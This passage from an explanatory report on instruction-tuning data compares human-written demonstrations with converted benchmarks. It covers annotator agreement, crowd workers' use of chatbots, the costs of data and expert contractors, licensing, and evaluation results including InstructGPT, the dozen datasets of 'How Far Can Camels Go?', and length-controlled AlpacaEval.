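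These percentages come from comparing answers, not writing them. Still, if two contractors disagree about which answer is better more than a quarter of the time, they would presumably also write rather different answers to the same request. This affects consistency of style more than correctness, because both answers might be fine. The contractors also did not write the customers' requests and, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, could misinterpret them, so some answers may not fit what the customer intended.

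Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that the disagreement extended beyond a few hard cases. They gave 720 pairs of model answers to 33 annotators in a graduate computer science course, with two annotators per pair. In one task, the annotators chose the better answer or declared no preference, and they made the same choice 59% of the time. The no-preference option makes this figure hard to compare with OpenAI's. In the other task, at a different time, the same people scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

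An annotator's scores implied the same preference as that annotator's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as different annotators agreed with each other. Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one task seldom did so in the other. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions, and a detailed guideline would probably have reduced the disagreement, but the result suggests that much of it comes from how the question is asked.

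High agreement between contractors wouldn't guarantee correct answers, since two people who know no chemistry can agree on a mistake. The tasks in OpenAI's screening test, such as judging sensitive text, don't show whether a candidate can find a bug in a program or explain a drug interaction. A writer without the relevant knowledge may still produce an answer with the right tone and length, and the model will learn the errors in it as well as the tone.

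### Answers that workers paste in

Workers who find a task too hard, or are in a hurry, can ask a chatbot to do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how often this happened on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Around 1 June 2023, they asked workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries of the same abstracts written before ChatGPT existed from summaries written by ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't been trained on.

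The classifier judged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46%, more likely than not to be model-written. At a stricter threshold of 98% probability, the number fell to 15, or 33%. The researchers had also recorded keystrokes as an independent check. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The sample is small, with a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points either way, and chatbots make it very easy to summarise a technical text.

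A larger study a month later produced similar numbers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a site that specialises in research studies, and estimated that about a third used a model. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 workers in nine groups. They asked some workers directly not to use a model, showed some the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The estimate was 27.6% in the group with no restrictions, and a direct request combined with either obstacle reduced it to about 16%.

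Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was not a reliable check. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed near-certain signs of model use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

The pasted summaries were more complete than the human ones by one measure. Earlier research had identified keywords for the essential information in each abstract, and summaries that the classifier judged model-written kept 40% of them, against 31% for the human ones. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, against 27% for human summaries. Workers who were asked directly not to use a model wrote somewhat worse summaries, even counting only those that the classifier judged human. Perhaps some of these workers had been using a model for help without pasting its text.

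Pasted answers may make purchased demonstrations more complete and consistent in style, but the buyer loses variety and the assurance that a person wrote the answers, which was the point of paying for them. Both measurements date from mid-2023, and the researchers expected their estimates to go out of date. One of their obstacles is already outdated, since chatbots can now read an image of a text. Neither study covered contractors who had passed a screening test and were working for a single company, so the rate among the writers of a carefully managed set could be quite different.

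### Meta's experience with bought data

In its 2023 paper on the Llama 2 models, Meta was unusually open about the quality of its training answers. The team began fine-tuning with public instruction data but found that many third-party datasets lacked diversity and quality, particularly for dialogue. So it set aside millions of these examples, had outside vendors' annotators write new ones, and reported that its results "notably improved". The team stopped after 27,540 examples, having concluded that tens of thousands were enough.

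One of Meta's published examples gives a fair idea of the quality of human-written demonstrations. The annotator wrote a request for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each, and answered it with a rhyming poem that names all ten in the right order. The answer is correct and complete and follows the request's unusual format, and benchmarks are unlikely to contain anything like it.

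The paper only partly supports the common reading of this change as a win for human demonstrations over converted benchmarks. "Third-party" describes only where the data came from, so the millions of discarded examples may have included other kinds of data besides benchmark items. The paper's account of this step also gives no scores for the models before and after the change. And Meta was building a chatbot, so answers written for dialogue suited its purpose better from the start.

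The same pages contain two warnings about human-written answers. Data from different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance, so it isn't safe to treat "human-written" as one level of quality. The team also took 180 examples and compared the annotators' answers by hand with answers from the model it had just fine-tuned. To its surprise, the model's were "often competitive". The team gives no percentage, and 180 examples is a small sample, but it found the result convincing enough to consider moving annotators from writing answers to comparing them. (Whether models should write the answers instead is a question for a later section.)

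Meta's finding is consistent with the evidence from the freelance summaries. By 2023, screened but non-specialist writers no longer answered ordinary requests clearly better than a good model did.

### Can a simple measurement find the good examples?

Checking answers by hand, as Meta did, is slow, and for a task collection with millions of records it is hopeless. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, asked whether a program could pick out the valuable records with a simple measurement. They tried four:

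- the total length of the record
- the response ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the request
- the rarity of the words in the answer
- the similarity in meaning between request and answer, as estimated by a small language model

For each measurement, they sorted the records from lowest to highest, cut the list into three parts with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each part. They did this with two base models of eight and nine billion parameters and with 10% samples of two task collections, Flan and Natural Instructions, for 48 training runs in all. They scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts reference answers kept out of training, and by a model judge that graded 100 generated answers from 1 to 10.

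The response ratio was the best guide. Records with relatively long answers gave the lowest perplexity with both models and both collections. Similarity in meaning also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on Flan the middle third by similarity did best. That third held the largest share, about half, of Flan's records with the highest response ratios. When the researchers removed all of those records and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the records with high similarity hardly changed the results for response ratio.

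The model judge's grades are less convincing. The top third by response ratio scored towards the upper end in every setting, but the ranges overlapped heavily, and each experiment used only one random seed.

The result could also be due largely to the length of the answers, not their quality. Only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. In the top third of the Flan records, the median request is 44 tokens and the median answer is 24.5, so the answer is roughly a third of the record. In the rest, the medians are 113.5 and 3, so the answer is under 3% of the record. For the same total number of tokens, the top third therefore gives the model perhaps ten times as many answer tokens to learn from. If perplexity is averaged over tokens, as it usually is, long answers also count the most in the test.

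Necula and colleagues give much the same explanation, and call the property that matters "answer-dense supervision". In Flan, reversed templates that ask for a whole review therefore have a high response ratio, while ordinary templates that ask for a review's sentiment have a low one, even when both use the same item.

The response ratio is a reasonable way to choose among converted benchmark items when the training budget is fixed, and it favours more complete answers. The experiments included no human demonstrations, so they don't show whether it would work as well on those. The ratio also doesn't detect errors. An XSum reference with an invented fact has the same ratio as an accurate one of the same length, and a wordy wrong answer scores better than a correct "yes".

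## What does each kind cost?

Researchers paid annotators for a benchmark's labels when they created it, so anyone who converts it into training data now gets the labels free and only has to write templates. Demonstrations have to be newly written, so someone has to pay writers for the time each answer takes or find volunteers, as OpenAssistant did.

If a demonstration takes 20 minutes to write and a template takes 10, OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations would take about 4,300 hours, and the 620 templates for FLAN's 62 datasets would take about 103. Both writing times are guesses, so the table also shows totals for demonstrations that take five minutes or three hours.

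Both pay rates come from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert contractors. According to Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, Mercor reports an average of $111 an hour on its own platform and $31 an hour for AI trainers in general. Mercor compiled the $31 figure from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed.

| Work | Hours | At $31 an hour | At $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
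| 13,000 demonstrations, 5 minutes each | 1,083 | $34,000 | $120,000 |
| 13,000 demonstrations, 20 minutes each | 4,333 | $134,000 | $481,000 |
| 13,000 demonstrations, 3 hours each | 39,000 | $1.2 million | $4.3 million |
| 620 templates, 10 minutes each | 103 | $3,200 | $11,500 |

A demonstration that takes 20 minutes to write costs between $10 and $37. If the templates produce a million records, each record costs about a cent or less.

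Five minutes may be the better estimate for OpenAI's set, since most of its answers are very short. Three hours is closer for some recent work. In an article that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the journalist Josh Dzieza described a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample requests, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, though part of that time went on the checklist, a newer product that a later section covers.

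The table leaves out screening, training, review and the middleman's margin. Mercor pays contractors over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and Dagens PS reports that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Its clients therefore seem to pay at least a third more than the contractors receive. At that markup, the $481,000 would rise to around $650,000.

Ten minutes per template is also too low for a carefully reviewed collection such as Super-NaturalInstructions. If each of its 1,616 tasks took contributors and reviewers three hours in all (another assumption), the total is about 4,850 hours, which is more than the estimate for OpenAI's demonstrations. The collection has about five million items, though, so that would still be only about 3.5 seconds of work per item.

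Demonstrations probably also go out of date faster. A model has little to learn from an answer it could have written itself, so the experts Dagens PS describes write problems that the current model fails, then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who does this work for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but he has seen the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. As models improve, each useful example is likely to need a more expert writer and more time.

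### Other evidence on rates

Mercor published both averages in the table, and it has an interest in looking generous next to the rest of the industry. A separate source, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, uses public listings from many platforms. Its median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour in early December 2026. At that rate, the 20-minute demonstrations would cost $390,000.

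Advertised pay varies so much between platforms that an average is little help for planning a budget. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Contractors may earn less than the advertised rates.

### Computing costs

Computing was a small part of the cost of fine-tuning in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that does a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9, about 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6% as much.

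To compare this with wages, suppose that a rented chip sustains a tenth of a petaflop per second and costs $2 an hour. Supervised fine-tuning then costs about $2,350, and training GPT-3 about $1.75 million. On these assumptions, the demonstrations cost at least 50 times as much as fine-tuning on them, but only 8% to 28% as much as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues likewise state that data collection and fine-tuning together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3.

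Training on task collections takes more computing because they have more records. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million FLAN records. One pass through a million records processes nearly five times as many records as 16 passes through 13,000, so with records of similar length the computing would cost around $11,000. That is more than the cost of writing the templates at $31 an hour, but the total is still far below the cost of the demonstrations.

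The computing for a small model can cost very little. Databricks trained its first Dolly model, which had six billion parameters, for less than $30, according to the company's press release for Dolly 2.0. These figures are not a guide to the cost of a leading model today.

### What the rest of the training text would cost

Developers pay for demonstrations, which are a tiny part of the text that a model trains on. Most of the rest comes from the web for free. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to rewrite all the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024.

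They priced the text by word count, regardless of quality. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. They compared the total for each model with an estimate of its training cost, which covers hardware and energy and, for a few models, staff.

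Kandpal and Raffel estimate that, for every model they studied, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. They give the overall range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. For GPT-4 it is 300. For three of the ten organisations whose recent training sets they examined, the text would have cost more than the organisation's annual revenue.

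These estimates are deliberately low. The same method puts the cost of writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition. The answers in OpenAI's demonstrations total roughly 400,000 words, judging by their average length, so Kandpal and Raffel's method would price them at under $1,000 instead of $134,000. Nearly all the cost of a demonstration is for wages above those the method assumes and for time the writer spends not typing.

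The estimate is a replacement cost that nobody would pay, because a company that had to spend more than its revenue on text would train on less text. Whether the original writers are owed anything is a separate question. Kandpal and Raffel give arguments against their own position that writers should be paid. One is that an engineer who learns something from a blog post and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share. Another is that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

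The argument also applies to converted benchmarks. Annotators may have been paid for their labels, but a benchmark of film reviews or news articles also contains the work of reviewers and reporters who wrote for other purposes. Benchmark data is cheap partly because these people get nothing when a developer trains on it.

### Pay for expert contractors in 2026

The market for human-written data is now large and has moved towards experts. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. Scale AI's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Many of these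 workers rate models' answers or write grading criteria, so the totals cover much more than demonstrations.

Advertised rates vary by field and country. Mint and Dagens PS give rates for Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the highest rate for lawyers. The Outlier rates come from an essay by Julián Posada of Yale University, which Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises.

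| Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 |
| Doctor, Mercor | $110–250 |
| Finance expert, Mercor | $60–180 |
| Doctor in the United States, Outlier | up to $180 |
| Lawyer, Mercor | $60–150 |
| Poet, Mercor | up to $150 |
| Video editor, Mercor | up to $45 |
| Swahili speaker in Tanzania, Outlier | up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog speaker in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 |

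Outlier's top rate for American doctors is 24 times its top rate for Tagalog speakers in the Philippines. The two groups differ in qualifications as well as location, so the ratio doesn't measure how much less Outlier pays for the same work in a poorer country.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income, because many contractors get few hours. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. Split evenly, $4 million a day is about $930 a week each, or roughly eight hours of work at $111 an hour. Some contractors want only a few hours, but others can't get more.

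A contractor whom the Turkish news site Bianet calls Victoria started on a project for a leading AI developer with 20 hours of paid work a week. Then the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. In her last two weeks she billed three hours in total and was not paid for the time she spent refreshing the page. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account, describes signing up for 20 hours a week for two months and getting 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended one morning without notice.

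A budget in paid hours understates the human effort because it leaves out unpaid time. If contractors wait one unpaid hour for every three they bill, the 4,300 hours for OpenAI's demonstrations become almost 5,800, and $111 an hour becomes $83.

Larger projects also end suddenly. In late 2025 Mercor stopped a project for Meta, leaving thousands of contractors without work on it. Contractors said Mercor then offered them similar work for less money, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Briefly's excerpt of the story adds that the project had over 5,000 workers at its peak, and that several had recently heard it would run until the end of the year. Infobae describes a designer who earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until her project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

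The companies dispute much of this. Mercor called the information about the Meta project "inaccurate" but wouldn't specify what was wrong, and it says contractors generally "choose when and how much to work". Scale AI told Reuters that contributors know their rate before they accept a task, and that rates reflect skills, location and project details, as The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years for a Paris research collective, disagrees that workers choose their hours, telling Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to."

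Courts have not resolved these pay disputes. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but denied breaking the law. Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement by 17 November 2026. Mercor faces a lawsuit in Texas over claims that it wrongly treated its experts as contractors and deducted hours before paying them.

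It is hard to tell how common the bad experiences are, since people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some contractors are satisfied. A doctor on Mercor told Fast Company that his hourly pay there matches his pay as a doctor. A laid-off car journalist in the Wall Street Journal report works 20 to 30 hours a week and thinks criticising news articles written by models has improved his own writing.

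Working conditions may also affect the data. Le Bonniec says Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task.

### Licences

A benchmark can be free to download and still be unusable in a product. Some licences allow any use as long as the user credits the source, others forbid commercial use, and some datasets have no clear licence. Anyone who merges hundreds of datasets into one task collection has to meet the terms of every one.

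A dataset's licence terms can be difficult to find. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and machine-learning experts traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. They found that popular hosting sites omitted over 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%, and that datasets closed to commercial use dominate in creative tasks, less common languages and variety of topics. A company that uses only commercially open data therefore loses access to some of the kinds of material that task collections already lack.

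Even a permissive licence usually has conditions, such as keeping the licence text and the copyright notice with the data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 96.5% of datasets labelled as permissive don't include the full licence text. A company that relies on the label alone may be unable to show that it has permission. The licence may also cover only the annotations. Much web text is under copyright, and the researchers who collected it for a benchmark may have had no right to license it to others.

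Databricks asked its employees to write Dolly's data mainly because of licensing. For the first Dolly, Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J, a base model with a permissive licence, on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 model-written records. Alpaca's licence forbids commercial use, so Databricks released the model for research only. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's terms also barred developers from using ChatGPT's output to train competing models, which ruled out the cheapest source of new answers.

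The employees' answers avoided both restrictions, but TensorFlow lists their licence as Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version of the dataset to offer it on the same terms. If each of the 15,000 records took 20 minutes, the total was 5,000 hours, or an hour for each of the company's 5,000 employees. Even at $31 an hour, which is surely too low for a software company, that is $155,000 of working time to replace data that had cost Databricks nothing.

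Buying answers from contractors can also raise ownership questions. Laura Kittel, an academic who got an offer from Mercor, read its contract as giving an unnamed client free rights to her past and future papers. When she tried to change the terms, an automated assistant told her she couldn't. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that the contract covers a worker's own writing only if the worker chooses to use it in a project.

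## Which kind trains models whose answers people prefer?

OpenAI began paying contractors for demonstrations before the FLAN and T0 collections came out in 2021. Ouyang and colleagues later tested whether this public data would have served OpenAI's customers just as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection and asked their contractors to compare the answers.

### OpenAI's comparison with FLAN and T0

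The team fine-tuned two copies of the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They trained one on FLAN, which has about 1.2 million records, and the other on a sample of about a million of T0's 96 million records. To decide when to stop, they scored the models' answers at different points in training with the reward model, which was trained on the contractors' preference comparisons. Both models scored best after 896,000 records. The FLAN model's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so more of the same data would probably not have helped it.

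This procedure helped the task collections, because it picked the version the contractors were most likely to prefer. The team used the same reward model to choose the best version of the model trained on demonstrations.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% (both ±4 points). These main results don't isolate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT had been through reinforcement learning on preference comparisons as well as training on demonstrations, while the FLAN and T0 versions had only supervised fine-tuning.

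A fairer comparison is with the model that OpenAI trained on the demonstrations alone. OpenAI used it as the baseline for the other models and reported each one's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred that model's answer to the baseline's. The win rate was 29.8% for FLAN and 26.8% for T0, each plus or minus two points, and 73.4% for InstructGPT.

The paper's introduction describes the FLAN and T0 versions as "slightly worse" than the demonstration-only model, while the results section calls them "worse". "Worse" fits the numbers better, because T0 trailed the demonstration-only model by about as much as that model trailed InstructGPT, and the improvement from reinforcement learning was not slight.

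The direct comparisons suggest a somewhat smaller gap, though. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-only model by odds of about 2.8 to 1, and the demonstration-only model beat FLAN by about 2.4 to 1. If these odds multiplied, InstructGPT would beat FLAN by 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time, but it actually won 78% of the time. Some requests may be so easy that all the models answer them about equally well, which would limit how often any model wins. Contractors could also declare a tie, so some of the roughly 70% of comparisons that FLAN and T0 didn't win may have been ties.

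The gap, whatever its exact size, didn't come from more data. OpenAI had about 12,700 demonstrations for training, while the FLAN version was trained on 70 times as many different records.

### Benchmark data still improved on the base model

Training on a task collection still improved the ratings of GPT-3's answers to open-ended requests, though less than training on demonstrations did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the contractors rated the FLAN and T0 versions above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a good prefix, which is text placed before the request to show the model how to respond. Two of the researchers competed to find this prefix. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and proposed two candidates, and the one with the highest reward model score was used.

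InstructGPT's record against each rival gives a similar order:

| Rival, all with 175 billion parameters | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% |

Training on nearly a million benchmark records improved GPT-3's answers, but a prompt prefix that two people spent an hour each working on improved them at least as much. This seems a small gain from FLAN and T0 for so much data, though the prefix relied on an ability the base model already had and had to be included in every request.

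### Did the test favour demonstrations?

The test favored OpenAI's data in two ways. First, its requests came from OpenAI's customers, as did some of the training requests. Nearly half asked for new text (see the section on coverage), and FLAN has little of that. Second, the judges belonged to the same team of contractors whose demonstrations and comparisons had been used to train OpenAI's models.

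The test requests, which came from customers, favoured InstructGPT over the demonstration-only model. Customers also wrote all of the roughly 31,000 requests used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, whereas contractors invented most of the requests paired with demonstrations. None of the customers in the test had contributed training data, so the requests were unfamiliar to both models, though the demonstration-only model had been trained on some similar ones.

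Whether familiar requests make the test unfair is also debatable. OpenAI wanted a model for its customers, so the obvious way to test it was on their requests. The result is a less reliable guide for someone with different users. FLAN would presumably have done much better on a test of translation and sentiment analysis.

The choice of judges is a more serious problem, because contractors might favour answers written the way they would write them. Ouyang and colleagues addressed this with a second, unscreened group of contractors who had produced no training data and who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained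 on.

Both checks suggest that the contractors' preferences weren't peculiar to a few individuals. But neither check included the FLAN or T0 versions, and all the judges worked from OpenAI's idea of a good answer. For the final tests, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks, and to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Few people would want a bare "yes" from a customer assistant, even if it were correct.

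The same guidelines counted "overly long or rambling answers" as unhelpful, so there is less reason to suspect a preference for long answers here than in later comparisons, which tended to reward them. Most of the demonstrations were also short, and the demonstration-only model beat FLAN and T0 even though the researchers suspected, from a separate test on toxic language, that it might be producing very short answers.

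### One base model, twelve datasets

OpenAI compared one set of demonstrations with two task collections. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues tested a dozen public datasets, including demonstrations from two sources. They fine-tuned the same base model, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on each dataset separately. They cut the largest collections to 100,000 records, put every record into the same chat format, and made two training passes through the data.

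They also trained on two mixtures. The "human" mixture combines Flan V2, Dolly and OpenAssistant with CoT, a set of benchmark problems with reasoning written by people. The name is a little misleading, since 80% of the mixture's records are converted benchmark items. The "human and GPT" mixture adds three datasets with answers written by OpenAI's models.

Five of the six tests were benchmarks:

- **MMLU** has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
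- **GSM** has school mathematics problems, of which the team used 200.
- **BBH** has 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task.
- **TyDiQA** has questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer.
- **Codex-Eval** has 164 programming problems, and the score is the estimated chance of solving one within ten attempts.

The sixth, AlpacaEval, has 805 mostly open-ended requests. GPT-4 judges each answer against one from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The score is the win rate. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

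| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | Codex-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
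| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No dataset gave the best results on every benchmark. Models trained on the task collections did well on MMLU and TyDiQA but almost never beat Davinci-003 on AlpacaEval. Models trained on OpenAssistant beat it more often than not.

On AlpacaEval, the choice of data mattered more than the size of the model. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on OpenAssistant won 51.4% of its comparisons, while a 65-billion-parameter one trained on the human mixture won 43.4%. ChatGPT won 83.6%.

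Although the model trained on Flan V2 scored only 3.2% on AlpacaEval, OpenAI's ratings suggest that the base model would have done even worse. Wang and colleagues didn't run the base model on AlpacaEval because it follows instructions so poorly without further prompting.

### Toxic and false answers

People presumably also prefer answers that are true and not hateful, and the same study measured both. ToxiGen is a set of requests designed to provoke hateful statements about particular groups, such as Muslims or women. The score is the percentage of answers that a classifier labels toxic, so lower is better. TruthfulQA consists of 818 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative. The table shows results for LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with a range where the paper's own tables give different values.

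| Training data | Toxic, 7B | Toxic, 13B | True and informative, 7B | True and informative, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.4 | 82.6 | 24–26 | 24–26 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 85.3 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 25–26 |
| Flan V2 | 77.5 | 61.4 | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| OpenAssistant | 39.2 | 5.2 | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Dolly | 72.1 | 78.9 | 30.1 | 32.9 |
| Human mixture | 51.8 | 76.9 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
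| Human and GPT mixture | 10.6 | 0.1 | 44.6 | 41.6 |

Again, OpenAssistant is well ahead of the task collections but Dolly is not. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained on Dolly was more toxic than the one trained on Flan V2 and about equally truthful. Human authorship alone can't explain why OpenAssistant's data is effective here, because people wrote Dolly's answers too.

The toxicity scores vary too much to support fine distinctions. OpenAssistant's score fell from 39.2% to 5.2% with the larger model, while the human mixture's rose from 51.8% to 76.9%, even though that mixture contains OpenAssistant. A low score can also mean that the model often refuses to answer. Wang and colleagues suspect this is true of their larger models trained on GPT-written answers, which were less toxic than ChatGPT.

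Truthfulness involves a similar trade-off. At 13 billion parameters, the OpenAssistant model's answers were true 57% of the time and informative 91% of the time. The Dolly model's answers were informative more often (99%) but true only 34% of the time.

### Why did Dolly do so much worse than OpenAssistant?

AlpacaEval's choice of requests can't account for much of the difference, though it might have favoured OpenAssistant, because 188 of the 805 requests come from that project's own evaluation set. The OpenAssistant model's 58.1% win rate is about 468 wins. Even if it won all 188 of those requests, it also won about 280 of the other 617, or 45%. Dolly's model won about 110 in total, so it can't have won more than 18% of those 617.

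This kind of overlap does not guarantee a high win rate. AlpacaEval takes 252 requests from the evaluation set of Self-Instruct, a project that had GPT-3 write training data. That is more than it takes from any other source, yet the model trained on Self-Instruct's data won only 5% of its comparisons.

The length of the training answers is a better explanation. The table lists all twelve datasets in order of average answer length, with the AlpacaEval win rates of the 13-billion-parameter models.

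| Dataset | Source of answers | Average answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Models | 357.8 | 70.5% |
| OpenAssistant | People | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Models | 161.8 | 63.1% |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | Models | 67.8 | 15.8% |
| Alpaca | Models | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| CoT | Benchmarks, with added reasoning | 53.2 | 6.0% |
| Baize | Models | 52.8 | 21.9% |
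| Super-NaturalInstructions | Benchmarks | 38.7 | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | Benchmarks | 31.2 | 3.2% |
| Self-Instruct | Models | 29.3 | 5.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | Models | 23.6 | 8.4% |

The three datasets with average lengths above 160 produced models that won more than half the time. None of the other nine produced a model that won more than 22% of the time. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca share the same 52,002 requests, but Davinci-003 wrote the answers in the first and GPT-4 wrote those in the second. Changing only the answers nearly tripled the win rate, but GPT-4's answers were both longer and better, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from length and how much from quality.

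Answer length explains only part of the results in the table. CoT and Baize have almost the same average answer length, yet the model trained on Baize won more than three times as often. Flan V2 and Super-NaturalInstructions also did worse than Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, whose answers are even shorter. So benchmark data seems to have some disadvantage on this test besides its short answers. Dolly also looks weak, since three datasets beat it even though its answers are the longest of the nine.

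The connection is even closer for the models' own answers. Wang and colleagues counted the unique tokens in each answer (a word that appears five times counts once) and averaged the counts for each 13-billion-parameter model. The correlation between these averages and the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

They then tried a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens. It gave most models a higher win rate than GPT-4 did, but its scores accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's. The researchers doubt that GPT-4 is merely counting tokens, because it does well at other tasks. Their finding can't show whether it is, because a model that writes fuller answers may also write better ones.

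### Correcting the scores for length

A cleaner test varies the length of the answers while keeping the model the same. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a line to each request asking for either a concise answer or as much detail as possible. It used a newer version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo both judges the answers and writes the ones they are compared with. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own normal answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Since the model and its knowledge were the same, much of that difference must come from length and style.

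To remove the effect, Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions. In simplified notation, the probability that a model beats the rival on request $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) + c\, g_x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's general quality relative to the rival's is $a$, the difference in length between the two answers is $d$, and the typical size of such differences is $s$. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an answer that is already very long has little effect. The last term allows for some requests being harder than others. Once the formula is fitted for a model, setting $d$ to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the rival's.

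With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three styles. The corrected scores also agreed better with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

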